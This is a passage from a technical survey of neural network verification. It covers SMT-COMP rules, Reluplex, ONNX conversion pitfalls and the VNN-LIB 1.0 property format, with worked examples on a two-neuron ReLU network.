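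For instances with unknown status, Winterer and colleagues count any sat or unsat answer as correct unless solvers disagree. If two solvers that made no errors on instances with known status give opposite answers, the organisers remove the instance from the results, so neither solver is penalised even though one must be wrong. If only one solver answers, a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

The contest also has an overall ranking, in which an error in a division loses a solver twice the points that a perfect score there would earn. Winterer and colleagues calculate that a team whose solver can solve a whole division should still enter it if the chance of an error is below about a third. They accept this because a harsher penalty might discourage new solvers.

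SMT-COMP has the same problem with near-copies of existing solvers as the SAT Competition. Since 2026, a solver that extends another team's work can win a division only if its penalised run time is at least 10% better than the original's. Its developers must also submit their source code.

### Models, cores and missing proofs

The contest has five tracks, and the evidence that solvers must provide differs between them:

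| Track | What the solver returns | How the organisers check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single Query | sat or unsat | recorded status |
| Incremental | a series of answers to one script | recorded status |
| Parallel | sat or unsat | recorded status |
| Model-Validation | a value for every declared symbol | a program evaluates the formula |
| Unsat-Core | a subset of the assertions | other solvers vote |

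In SMT-LIB, a solution is called a model. For property B, a model would give values for x0 and x1, and a checking program called Dolmen would substitute them into the formula. A model that fails this check counts as an error. Models are harder to write down in some theories than in others. For example, the solutions of x·x = 2 can't be written as finite decimals. In 2026 the divisions with non-linear arithmetic, arrays and datatypes were experimental, and the organisers had to propose new syntax for their models.

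An unsat core is a subset of the assertions that is contradictory on its own. Suppose the query for property A lists the four input bounds and y ≥ 2.5 as five separate assertions. Then x1 ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5 are enough for a contradiction. The inputs to the two neurons differ by 2·x1, which is at most 2, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so y cannot exceed 2. The core therefore shows that property A holds for every value of x0, which the result unsat alone does not show. Solvers earn points for each assertion they leave out. To check a core, the organisers run other solvers on it and accept it if more of them return unsat than sat. This check is weaker than a proof because several solvers can make the same mistake.

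Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 rules of SMT-COMP include a track for proofs, whereas the SAT Competition has required proofs in its Main Track since 2016. SMT-LIB has a `get-proof` command that asks a solver for a proof, but the standard accepts any bracketed expression as the reply, so a checker written for one solver may not work for another. Besson, Fontaine and Théry proposed a common format in *A Flexible Proof Format for SMT*, when version 2 of SMT-LIB was current, and noted that many solvers already produced proofs. A common format is harder to design for SMT than for SAT because each theory needs its own kinds of proof step.

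Some solvers check their own answers instead. The 2026 version of SMTInterpol checks its proofs and models before it reports a result, except for sat answers to formulas with quantifiers. This makes its answers more reliable, but it doesn't help the organisers check other solvers' unsat answers.

### What the organisers claim

Before the first SMT-COMP, its organisers pointed to steady improvement in the solvers that entered older contests, including the SAT Competition. They admitted that the contests' exact role was "hard to measure" and that their evidence was anecdotal. *6 Years of SMT-COMP*, by Barrett, Deters and colleagues, later reported experiments in which SMT solvers improved significantly over the contest's first six editions. This is stronger evidence of improvement, but it does not show how much the solvers would have improved without the contest.

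The claims about the format are easier to support. The standard's editors write that they expected a common language and library to make solvers easier to compare and to advance the field, as an earlier library had done for SAT. They consider these expectations "largely met". They are judging their own project, but it is easy to check that most current SMT solvers read SMT-LIB and that much of the published experimental work uses its library. *The SMT Competition* reports that by 2018 SMT-COMP had 25 competing solvers, 115 divisions and 342,498 instances. The contest probably helped to spread the format, since teams had to support it to enter. Wide adoption alone does not show that the format led to better algorithms.

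### From SMT to ReLU networks

Neural network verification took both methods and notation from SMT solving. Katz and colleagues presented their 2017 verifier, Reluplex, as an SMT solver for neural networks. It works in the theory of linear real arithmetic, extended with a built-in ReLU constraint.

A general SMT solver has no such constraint, so it has to treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases. It typically combines a SAT solver with a program for arithmetic. The SAT solver picks a case for each neuron, and the arithmetic program checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a common solution. If they don't, the SAT solver learns a clause that rules out this combination and often many others, then tries again. For an ACAS Xu network there are 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Learned clauses can remove large groups of them, but the arithmetic program can't use the fact that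 the two cases belong to one simple function.

Reluplex puts off the choice by letting a candidate solution violate some ReLU constraints for a while and repairing them one at a time. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method that moves from one candidate solution to another until all the linear constraints hold.

The query for property B shows how this works. Let a1 = x0 + x1 and a2 = x0 − x1 be the inputs to the two neurons. If we ignore the ReLU constraints and require only that h1 and h2 are not negative, one solution has x0, x1, a1, a2 and h2 all equal to 0 and h1 = y = 1.5. This satisfies the ReLU constraint for the second neuron but not for the first, which has an input of 0 and an output of 1.5. One possible repair is to raise a1 to 1.5 while keeping a2 at 0, which moves the inputs to (0.75, 0.75). All the constraints now hold, so this point is a counterexample, found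 without splitting on a neuron. Reluplex splits only when the same neuron keeps needing repairs.

This difference probably explains much of the result in the first section, where Reluplex solved all eight simple ACAS Xu queries and no general SMT solver solved more than two. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLU. Results from the optimisation program Gurobi are some further evidence. According to its logs, it was fast on the three queries it could solve without splitting into cases. It timed out on the other five.

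Faster arithmetic may also have contributed to the gap. SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, as the theory of reals requires, while Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues note that exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower. Rounding errors could in principle lead Reluplex to a wrong answer, so it gave up some of the certainty that SMT solvers offer. It is not possible to tell from eight queries how much of the gap came from ReLU support and how much from faster arithmetic.

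Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a new implementation of the same method. It also uses bound propagation, which works layer by layer and so requires a description of how the neurons are connected. A list of constraints like the script above does not give this directly, so Marabou tries to reconstruct the layers and can use bound propagation only if it succeeds. A network file already contains the layers, and Marabou's main format for such files is now ONNX.

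## ONNX and the conversion of network files

Before VNN-COMP settled on shared formats in 2021, a benchmark written for one verifier was often useless to another. In *DNNV* (2021), Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer list what 13 verifiers could read:

| Verifier | Network format | Property format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reluplex | Reluplex-NNET | none, properties in the source code |
| Neurify | Neurify-NNET | none, properties in the source code |
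| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | RLV |
| MIPVerify | its own Julia interface | its own Julia interface |
| four ERAN tools, including DeepPoly | part of ONNX, or two formats of their own | ERAN's Python interface |
| Marabou | Reluplex-NNET, or part of ONNX | its own Python interface |
| nnenum | part of ONNX | its own Python interface |
| VeriNet | Neurify-NNET, or part of ONNX | its own Python interface |

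Seven of the 13 could read at least some ONNX files, so a common network format was already emerging. The way users specified properties was less standardized. To check a new property with Neurify, for example, a user had to write code and recompile the program.

Researchers converted popular benchmarks by hand. ACAS Xu was originally in Reluplex-NNET format, with its properties in Reluplex's code. It was later available in RLV for BaB and BaBSB, and in ONNX for RefineZono, whose code also contained the properties. Other benchmarks remained limited to one verifier. Neurify's developers had a benchmark with 200 properties of DAVE, a self-driving network, but no other verifier had used it, which Shriver and colleagues attribute to its format.

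### Translating between the formats

The program DNNV does these conversions automatically. The user gives it an ONNX network, the name of a verifier and a property written in DNNP, a small language embedded in Python. DNNV simplifies the network, rewrites the property if necessary, translates both and runs the verifier. If the verifier returns sat, DNNV runs the network on the counterexample to confirm it.

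The simplification step replaces operations that few verifiers support with more common ones. Batch normalisation is a good example. It rescales a value z using a stored mean m and variance v and two learned numbers γ and β:

> γ · (z − m) / √v + β

Suppose a layer computes z = 2x + 1 and the batch normalisation after it has mean m = 3, variance v = 4, scale γ = 6 and shift β = 1. The normalisation outputs 3·(z − 3) + 1, which equals 6x − 5. DNNV can therefore delete the normalisation and change the layer's weight from 2 to 6 and its constant from 1 to −5. A verifier that does not support batch normalisation can then read the network.

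DNNV can also change the form of a property by adding layers to the network. Some verifiers can only check whether one output always exceeds another. Property B of the two-neuron network, that y stays below 1.5, does not have this form. DNNV would add a neuron s = relu(1.5 − y) and a second output that is always 0, and the verifier would then check whether s is always greater than 0. Since s is 0 exactly when y is 1.5 or more, the new problem has the same counterexamples as the original. Benchmark writers later used similar tricks for properties that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express.

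Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks and checked which of the 13 verifiers could run on each. They excluded 24 of the 247 combinations because the verifier could not handle activation functions in the networks. Of the other 223, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) with it. DNNV increased the number of benchmarks Planet could run on from 5 to 16, and the number nnenum could run on from 1 to 13.

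These numbers measure only whether a verifier could start on a benchmark, not whether it could solve any of it. Still, they suggest that many of the barriers had little to do with verification methods, since translation and rewriting removed 98 of the 155 gaps. Connecting DNNV to the 13 verifiers took only about 2,000 of its 8,400 lines of code. VNN-COMP instead required entrants to read the common formats themselves.

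### Inside an ONNX file

ONNX's project page describes it as an open format for AI models that lets developers move them between tools. Its current focus is inference, which means running a model after training. The file is binary, but for the two-neuron network its content would amount to this:

```
opset    ai.onnx, version 18
input    x    float32 [1, 2]
output   y    float32 [1, 1]
weights  W1   float32 [2, 2]   1, 1, 1, -1
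         W2   float32 [2, 1]   1, -1
nodes    a = MatMul(x, W1)
         h = Relu(a)
         y = MatMul(h, W2)
```

Every value here is a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The input `x` has one row and two columns, which hold x0 and x1. Multiplying `x` by `W1` gives x0 + x1 and x0 − x1, `Relu` turns these into h1 and h2, and the last line subtracts h2 from h1.

Each node applies one operator, and the names of the nodes' inputs and outputs connect them into a graph. The ONNX specification forbids cycles and requires every node to be listed after the nodes it depends on. Bound propagation can follow the same order. The weights, which ONNX calls initializers, may be in a separate file if they are large.

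The first line declares the opset, a numbered snapshot of the operator definitions. ONNX changes often to keep up with machine learning software. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) counts 18 opsets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates to operators. Because each file declares its opset, an old file should keep its meaning when operators change.

ONNX's rules require an implementation to support every operator in a model's declared opset or reject the model. Verifiers that followed this rule would have to reject almost every model, because they support few operators. According to Shriver and colleagues, in 2021 the ERAN tools supported 22 operators, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each. In practice, a verifier tries to read any file that uses only operators it supports.

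Supporting an operator takes much more work in a verifier than in a program that runs networks. To run a sigmoid, a program only needs to compute its value at one point. A verifier that uses bound propagation needs a rule that encloses the sigmoid's values over a whole range of inputs, and its developers have to make sure the rule is sound. SobolBox avoids this work because it only samples and optimises the network's outputs, so it can treat the whole file as a black box.

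### From PyTorch to a verifier

A network trained in PyTorch, the most widely used training software in Jajal and colleagues' survey, is a Python program that may contain conditions and loops. One way to export it is tracing, in which the exporter runs the program on an example input and records the operations. Suppose the program brightens dark images before classifying them. If the example is a bright image, the recording won't include the brightening step. The ONNX file then describes a different network from the one that was trained, and a proof about dark images would apply only to the file. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists missed control flow among several ways a network's meaning can change between training and verification.

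The exporter also has to find ONNX operators for each PyTorch operation, and there isn't always an exact match. For instance, PyTorch's `torch.max` can return both the largest value in a row and its position, and it becomes two nodes in ONNX.

The verifier then converts the ONNX file into its own internal form. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in PyTorch, so a PyTorch network is converted to ONNX and then back to PyTorch. Other entrants in 2026 used MATLAB or JAX, a numerical library for Python. Ladner and colleagues report that one tool, ACT, has its own intermediate representation. Comparing verifiers can reveal a mistake in this second conversion, because it affects only one verifier, but not a mistake in the export to ONNX, which affects all of them equally.

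#### Axes, batches and pixel values

An ONNX file has to specify the number of dimensions of each input, but not what each dimension represents. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels might be a tensor of size 3 × 32 × 32, with the colour channel first, or 32 × 32 × 3, with the channel last. Many networks and property files flatten the image into a list of 3,072 numbers. The second number in the list is the red value of the second pixel if the channel comes first, but the green value of the first pixel if it comes last. Both lists have the same length, so a mix-up causes no error message.

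*ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, from the manual for the MATLAB-based verifier NNV, describes two ways to load an ONNX network. The recommended way is to use MATLAB's own importer and then convert the result with `matlab2nnv`. The user has to tell the importer what each dimension is, for example with the code `BCSS` for a batch of images with channels and two spatial dimensions. The other way is to use a direct converter, `onnx2nnv`, and the manual's example for it has no such setting.

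A wrong input order can be hard to spot even in the two-neuron network. If a tool swapped x0 and x1, it would still give the right answers for properties A and B and find the same counterexample, (1, 1), because the input square is symmetric. But if the query limited x1 to at most 0.5 and left x0 between 0 and 1, the largest possible y would be 1. The tool would limit x0 instead, find y = 1.5 at (0.5, 1), and report a violation of a true property such as "y stays below 1.2".

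The batch dimension causes a related problem. Training software processes many inputs at once, and the first dimension of a tensor usually counts them, which is why `x` has size [1, 2] rather than [2] in the listing above. ONNX allows a name such as N in place of the 1 to show that the size can vary. A property normally concerns a single input, so the verifier has to set N to 1 and keep track of which dimension is the batch dimension.

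Normalisation can also change what a property means. Image networks usually expect pixel values with the dataset's mean subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation. This step may be part of the ONNX graph or happen before the network receives the image. In Shriver and colleagues' example with pictures of clothing, the mean is 0.286 and the standard deviation 0.353, so pixel values from 0 to 1 become values from about −0.81 to 2.02. A perturbation of 0.1 in the original image becomes 0.1/0.353, or about 0.28. If the query uses 0.1 without this division, a proof covers perturbations only about a third as large as intended.

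#### Operators and shapes that a verifier cannot handle

Unsupported operators are easier to notice, because the verifier usually fails or its developers don't enter the benchmark. Limited operator support was still a problem in 2026. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, supported only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. It entered 11 of the 30 benchmarks in that year's contest.

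David Shriver, who had led the earlier work on DNNV, developed another new entrant, Agate. It supported most common operators, but not those whose output size depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing. For example, a network might compute a position from its input and keep only the values before that position, so that it keeps three values for one input and seven for another. Such operators are hard to support in JAX, on which Agate is built, because JAX compiles programs for arrays of fixed size. They also make bound propagation harder in general. If the position could be anywhere from 3 to 7, the number of ranges to compute for the next layer is unclear.

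#### Opsets and precision

A verifier can misread an older file if it implements the latest definition of an operator and ignores the opset version the file declares. Converting all files to a recent opset would help, but the conversion software is incomplete. LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts ONNX, lists wider coverage for the ONNX version converter among the plans for a coming release. VNN-COMP 2026 checked counterexamples with fixed versions of ONNX and ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX files.

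The network may change for the last time after verification, when engineers install it on its final hardware. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, tested for such changes in two helicopter networks at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. They ran one, which estimates the aircraft's weight, in several number formats on 4,288 samples and recorded the largest difference from the original model's output. The difference had to stay below 0.008 to meet all the accuracy requirements.

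| Number format | Largest difference | Within the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| bfloat16, with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | no |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | yes |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | no |

A verifier's proof also needs a margin. If it shows that the 32-bit network stays below a limit by only 0.001, the 16-bit version could still exceed that limit. These differences come from samples, so the true maximum difference may be larger.

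### How often conversion fails

Jajal and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on failures, though their data are from 2023 and the software has changed since. They surveyed 92 engineers, 39 of whom used ONNX. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with it, 32 reported having some.

They also analysed 200 resolved bug reports, 100 each for the converters from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX. About three quarters of the failures (148) happened while the converter was replacing the original operations with ONNX operators. The converter crashed in 112 cases, and in 65 it produced a file that looked valid but computed something different from the original model. One PyTorch report describes a model whose prediction changed after conversion. For verification, a wrong model is much worse than a crash, because the verifier can then prove properties of the wrong network.

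Bug reports cannot show how common such errors are, because nobody files a report when a conversion works. Jajal and colleagues therefore also converted models themselves and compared the outputs before and after. The outputs differed for 20 of 1,605 real models (1%) and 320 of 3,544 artificial models (9%), which a program had generated to cover unusual combinations of operators. Individual operators did not explain the errors, but particular sequences of operators might. Bugs correlated only weakly (0.34) with the size of the opset change, although the researchers had expected more bugs after larger changes.

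These rates may be too high, because the test for different behaviour was very strict. Jajal and colleagues counted any output difference of 10⁻⁷ or more, which was the PyTorch exporter's threshold. In Valot and colleagues' tests, ordinary 32-bit versions of both helicopter networks differed from the originals by 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷, so they would have failed this test. Some of the 340 models may have had only harmless rounding differences. But the comparison used a limited number of inputs for each model, so it could have missed errors on other inputs.

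More recent work suggests that conversion still takes manual effort. Valot and colleagues exported two networks to ONNX and used code generators to turn the files into C code for an aircraft computer. They always had to adjust the exported file first, because the generators did not support some of its operators or settings. One of the networks, a weight estimator, depends on the LSTM operator, a component with a form of memory. None of the generators they considered supported this operator, so they had to rebuild the network by hand in another tool.

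ONNX includes a program that checks files against the specification. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a file does not run this checker, and a file that passes the check can still contain nodes that break the specification. The checker also can't verify that the exported network computes the same function as the original, because it reads only the exported file.

### What the operators mean

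Even after a perfect conversion, the exact meaning of the ONNX file can remain unclear. The ONNX specification is presented as normative, but it is mostly written in English, and most operators have no mathematical definition precise enough for a proof (a formal semantics). Some operators are defined by a graph of simpler ones, which only helps if those have precise definitions.

Valot and colleagues find that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack critical details. Writing definitions in English does not by itself cause such gaps, since SMT-LIB also explains its theories in mathematical English but settles cases such as division by zero. ONNX also records the number format of each tensor but does not define what happens when a result does not fit. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 is out of range. One program might return 127 and another −128. A verifier has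 to pick one of these behaviors, and the property that the result is never negative holds only for the first.

ONNX has an official test suite for programs that run its files, which fills part of the gap but only covers particular inputs. The software company emmtrix reported in *New Milestone* (March 2026) that its C code generator passed about 98% of the tests, roughly the same as ONNX's own reference implementation.

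Anyone who translates ONNX into a more precise language has to decide the details that ONNX leaves unspecified. *CAMUS* (2019) describes an early converter, ONNX2SMT, which turned networks into its own internal form and then into SMT-LIB formulas. It supported common operators such as addition, multiplication and convolution, but not yet reshaping. A solver's answer about such a formula depends on how the converter translates each operator.

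A working group within the ONNX community is trying to settle these questions for everyone. It is developing SONNX, a safety-related profile that restricts ONNX and defines it precisely. In January 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues still called the group "embryonic". Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the University of Minho among the group's members. The industries involved need to show regulators that the installed program computes the same function as the trained network. Jenn presented the group's method and first results in *SONNX*, a talk at the 2026 DATE conference.

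The group's members had produced two papers by mid-2026. The first defines individual operators, and its supporting files are public as *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Each operator has a description in words, formulas and examples, followed by two formal specifications in Why3, a system for proving programs correct. One specification gives the operator's mathematical meaning, and the other describes a computation on arrays in memory, with a proof that it matches the first. Why3 generates C code from the second specification. Critical Software suggests using this code as a trusted reference for testing faster programs.

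The second paper does the same for whole graphs. It defines what it means to execute an ONNX graph and proves that a concrete implementation always gives the same, correct result.

The work published so far covers only a subset of ONNX's operators, and the only complete network among the public files is a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. The work shows that precise definitions are possible, but not yet that they can keep up with ONNX's growth. VNN-LIB 2.0 approaches the same lack of precise definitions through the language for specifying properties, using what is called a network theory.

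George and colleagues propose to avoid much of the conversion. Their system, TorchLean, defines networks inside Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and uses the same definition to run and to verify them. Two of the group, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, also lead the α,β-CROWN team. The group points out that a robustness certificate for the wrong batch axis certifies a different computation. The approach works best for networks that engineers write in TorchLean from the start, because networks from elsewhere still have to be imported.

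### A format for running networks

Many of these difficulties follow from ONNX's purpose. DIMACS was designed for stating problems, so a single DIMACS file contains the whole problem. An ONNX file only describes a function, so a verification instance needs a second file for the property. The two files must agree on the order and scale of the inputs.

Whoever writes a DIMACS file does the work of translation, so a SAT solver from the 1990s can still read most of today's problems. With ONNX, each new operator can mean more work for the developers of every verifier, and a verifier from 2021 might not support the operators in a new network. The list of operators also keeps growing for reasons unrelated to verification. LF AI & Data, for example, lists support for generative AI as a priority for the next release.

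ONNX is a reasonable choice despite its complexity because engineers can already export their networks to it, and anyone can run the file to test a counterexample. A format with only weighted sums and ReLU would be far easier to define, like DIMACS. But it could not directly represent the vision transformers in the 2026 contest, whose softmax operations are not piecewise linear, and every other network would need one more conversion before verification.

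## VNN-LIB 1.0 and the properties it could not express

Four researchers at two Italian universities developed VNN-LIB, the format for the property file: Stefano Demarchi and Armando Tacchella at Genoa, and Dario Guidotti and Luca Pulina at Sassari. Tacchella and Pulina had published a method for verifying neural networks in 2010 and a paper on using SMT solvers for the task in 2012. They had also helped write a history of the contests for quantified Boolean formulas, a harder problem related to SAT.

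VNN-COMP adopted a preliminary version of the format in 2021, two years before Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) published their paper on it, *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. They write that SATLIB, SMT-LIB and two similar libraries, together with their contests, "contributed substantially to the progress" of their fields. They hoped for similar results in neural network verification but expected the work to be harder, because a network takes more effort to describe than a list of clauses in a DIMACS file.

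They built a program called CoCoNet to help with this. A user can assemble a network from blocks on the screen or load an existing one, enter limits on its inputs and outputs in a form, and save the network and the property as two files. CoCoNet can also convert PyTorch networks to ONNX. Engineers would not have to learn VNN-LIB, and developers of verifiers would need to support only one format. Andrea Gimelli, one of two students who designed CoCoNet's interface, later co-authored VNN-LIB 2.0.

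The 2023 paper defines VNN-LIB to include the network file as well as the property file. It lists 21 ONNX operators, enough for networks whose layers form a single chain. It leaves out residual networks, in which some values skip over layers, although VNN-COMP had already used such networks in 2022. People now generally use the name VNN-LIB for the property file alone.

### Properties A and B as files

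This is the query for property B of the two-neuron network, that y stays below 1.5:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

; precondition
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

; negated postcondition
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

The file for property A is the same except that the last line has 2.5 instead of 1.5. VNN-LIB has no counterpart to SMT-LIB's `push` and `pop`, so each query needs its own file. The layout follows the examples in Ma's *TorchVNNLIB*, which describes a program that converts contest files into a format that loads faster.

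An SMT solver given only this file could set `Y_0` to 1.5 and report a solution, because nothing in the file connects `Y_0` to the inputs. By convention, variables whose names begin with X are the network's inputs and those whose names begin with Y are its outputs, numbered in the order of the flattened tensor. The verifier reads the function that maps inputs to outputs from the ONNX file.

VNN-LIB 1.0 has no way to refer to a whole tensor, so the files grow with the number of network inputs and outputs. For one benchmark with 792 inputs and 10 outputs, declaring the variables takes 802 lines and bounding the inputs takes another 1,584. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the same robustness property fits on one line in mathematical notation. In VNN-LIB 1.0, a query that bounds all 150,528 inputs of the contest's largest image classifier would run to more than 450,000 lines.

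### Disjunctions of conjunctions

All the assertions in a file must hold at once, which suits some properties well. The query for ACAS Xu property 3, for example, requires the "clear of conflict" score to be the lowest. If `Y_0` is that score, four assertions express this: `Y_0 <= Y_1`, `Y_0 <= Y_2`, `Y_0 <= Y_3` and `Y_0 <= Y_4`.

A robustness query has one alternative for each wrong class, so it needs an "or". With three classes, of which class 0 is correct, it looks like this:

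```
(assert (or
    (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
    (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))
))
```

Two separate assertions would require both wrong classes to score at least as high as the correct one. An image with scores of 2, 3 and 1 for classes 0, 1 and 2 would not satisfy the query, even though the network misclassifies it as class 1. The verifier could then return unsat for a network that is not robust. With 100 classes, the correct query has 99 alternatives, one for each wrong class.

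Contest files use this pattern, a disjunction of conjunctions, for inputs as well as outputs. An "or" over inputs describes several boxes. Each combination of an input box and an output alternative is then a separate small problem, with a fixed region and a fixed list of inequalities. The query is sat if any of these problems has a solution, and unsat otherwise.

Any combination of "and" and "or" can be rewritten as a disjunction of conjunctions, but the result may be enormous. For example, requiring each of 100 inputs to be either 0 or 1 takes 2^100 alternatives, one for each combination of values. One contest benchmark encodes SAT formulas as networks with up to 100 such inputs. Its author let the inputs range over all of [0, 1] and added a second output to the network, which is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. The query then needs only one more comparison, which requires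 the second output to be at most 0.

### Parsers that disagreed

Roy and colleagues say that version 1.0 lacked a formal syntax, a type system and a formal semantics, and that it could express too few properties. Cordeiro and colleagues made most of the same criticisms a year earlier. Both groups include people who worked on version 2.0, so they had an interest in showing that version 1.0 fell short. But other sources, including parsers written for the contest, support much of the criticism.

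VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal syntax, so no document settled whether a file was valid. In practice, much depended on an example parser that Stanley Bak, one of the organisers, had written for VNN-COMP. According to its documentation, Shriver's Python package *vnnlib* should read every file that Bak's parser could, and more. A benchmark author who tested a file only with Shriver's package could therefore have produced a file that Bak's parser rejected.

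The sources also write variables differently. Demarchi and colleagues recommend a notation that keeps a tensor's dimensions, such as `X_0-1` for row 0 and column 1, but permit the flattened numbering that contest files use. They require the names to match those in the ONNX file, while the contest relies on the letters X and Y. Roy and colleagues' sample of version 1.0 leaves out the declarations and uses `X0`, without an underscore, which the code Ma describes would not recognise.

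Strict inequalities are another difference. Ladner and colleagues report that the parser of one 2026 entrant, Agate, did not support them, and the code that Ma presents has no case for them either. This matters when the network's output can exactly equal the bound in the property. The two-neuron network satisfies y ≤ 2, so the negated property, y > 2, is unsat. A tool that used y ≥ 2 because it lacked strict inequalities would return (1, 1) as a counterexample to a true property.

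VNN-LIB 1.0 is only approximately a subset of SMT-LIB, though it is commonly described as one. Contest files contain negative bounds in the form `-0.5`. Standard SMT-LIB has no negative literals, and the same value is written `(- 0.5)`, so a strict SMT-LIB parser would treat `-0.5` as the name of an undeclared variable.

The format spread despite these limits. Ladner and colleagues note that it was simple to parse, but that each team had to write its own parser, which led to subtle differences. Some of these parsers were also slow. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* reports that the new shared parsers ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

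### Files with more than one meaning

Even when every parser accepts a file, people can interpret its assertions differently. In the contest, the assertions describe a counterexample, while in the 2023 paper they describe the safe outputs. The paper's example is a network for adaptive cruise control, which takes a car's speed, its speed relative to another car and the distance between them, and suggests an acceleration. The property is that the acceleration stays between −3 and 1. If someone wrote this range directly into a file, a contest verifier would search for an input that produces an acceleration in that range. It would probably find one at once and report the property as violated.

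Ma's description also departs from the contest's convention. Ma explains the assertion `(>= Y_0 Y_1)` as a requirement that the first output always be at least as large as the second, whereas a contest verifier would treat it as the failure to look for. Ma's sample code also declares a property verified once it has proved a single alternative of an "or", but under the contest's rules a proof has to rule out every alternative. In the three-class example, showing that class 1 never reaches the correct class does not rule out class 2. The code comes from a blog post, not a contest entry, but Ma had worked with VNN-COMP files for the 2024 contest.

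Cordeiro and colleagues see the manual negation as a defect in its own right. The higher-level languages CAISAR and Vehicle avoid some of this work by letting users state the property in a form closer to ordinary mathematics, which a program then translates into queries for the verifiers. But nobody can prove such a translation correct while the meaning of the target language is undefined. Programs that simplify queries or check proof certificates have the same problem.

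The numbering of tensor elements was ambiguous too. Demarchi and colleagues state that elements are numbered in row-major order, which numbers the first row before the second, but their formula numbers them column by column. In a tensor with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0 and column 1 is number 1 in row-major order and number 2 by the formula. Two tools, one following the text and the other the formula, would therefore put bounds on different elements, and neither would report an error.

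Version 1.0 also left the type of arithmetic open. The property file declares every variable as `Real`, while the network usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The answer can depend on which of the two the verifier uses. One example is the property that the two-neuron network's output y is above 0 whenever x1 is at least 0.000000001. This is true in exact arithmetic, because y is either x0 + x1 or 2·x1. But if x0 is 1 and x1 is 0.000000002, a 32-bit program rounds both x0 + x1 and x0 − x1 to 1, so it computes y as 0. The query is therefore unsat for real numbers and sat for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues object that whoever wrote the query could not specify which answer they wanted.

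### Whether version 1.0 allowed arithmetic

Accounts disagree about whether a version 1.0 query could add variables together or multiply them by constants. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, which implies that version 1.0 could express them. Cordeiro and colleagues call the language a subset of QF_LRA, the SMT-LIB logic for linear real arithmetic, but a subset might leave out the arithmetic.

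The 2023 paper sets no such limit. It adopts SMT-LIB as the property language and describes it as expressive enough for complex specifications. As specified, version 1.0 therefore allowed constraints such as 2·Y_0 − 1.5·Y_1 ≥ 3, and Ma gives a nearly identical example of VNN-LIB.

Benchmark authors could write such linear constraints, but verifiers in the contest often had nowhere to store them. The property loader in NNV returns lower and upper bounds for each input and a list of output properties. Ma's program stores a table of input bounds and a matrix of coefficients for the outputs. That matrix can hold a weighted sum of outputs, but neither format can represent X_0 + X_1 ≤ 1, which relates two inputs, or Y_0 ≤ 2·X_1, which relates an output to an input. The two accounts are compatible if Ladner and colleagues are describing what the contest's tools supported and Roy and colleagues are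 describing the language.

This restriction also affected properties that seem to involve only simple bounds. Suppose a network receives the sum of two sensor readings, a and b, as x0 and their difference as x1. Requiring both readings to be positive places one bound on a and one on b. An SMT-LIB script can declare a and b and link them to x0 and x1 with equations, but a VNN-LIB file may mention only the network's own inputs and outputs, so whoever writes the property must first eliminate a and b. The result is x0 + x1 > 0 and x0 − x1 > 0, which are no longer bounds on single inputs.

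### Building the property into the network

A version 1.0 query also concerns only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor, applied once. It cannot compare a network with a compressed version of itself, compare one network's outputs at two different inputs, or constrain a hidden neuron. Benchmark authors often got around these limits by changing the network so that a simple query was enough. Four benchmarks in the 2026 contest do this in different ways.

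LinearizeNN checks whether a set of linear formulas approximates, within a margin, a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. For an input x, the controller's output should lie between Ax + b plus a lower margin and Ax + b plus an upper margin, where A and b come from the linear formula. The limits on the output therefore depend on the input. Because of what it calls "the VNN-LIB limitation", LinearizeNN adds a skip connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network, followed by a linear layer for the formula. The new layer computes the difference between the controller's output and Ax + b, so the query only has to compare this difference with two constants.

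VNN-LIB could not express the ml4acopf property directly because it has no trigonometric functions. The ml4acopf networks predict how to run an electrical grid, and the property is that the predictions do not violate physical and operating limits by more than a set tolerance. Computing the violations takes sines, cosines and squares. The authors therefore added layers that compute the violations, so that the query needs only a threshold. The prediction part uses only matrix multiplication and ReLU, so a verifier that supports only ReLU activations, such as Bright, could process that part but not the combined network.

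The system behind part of the NN4Sys benchmark uses several networks to find records in a database. The first network's prediction determines which of several second-stage networks runs next. This step was difficult or impossible for verifiers to handle, so the authors trained one larger network to do the whole job. Unlike adding layers, this produces different weights from the original system's, so a proof about the new network does not carry over to that system.

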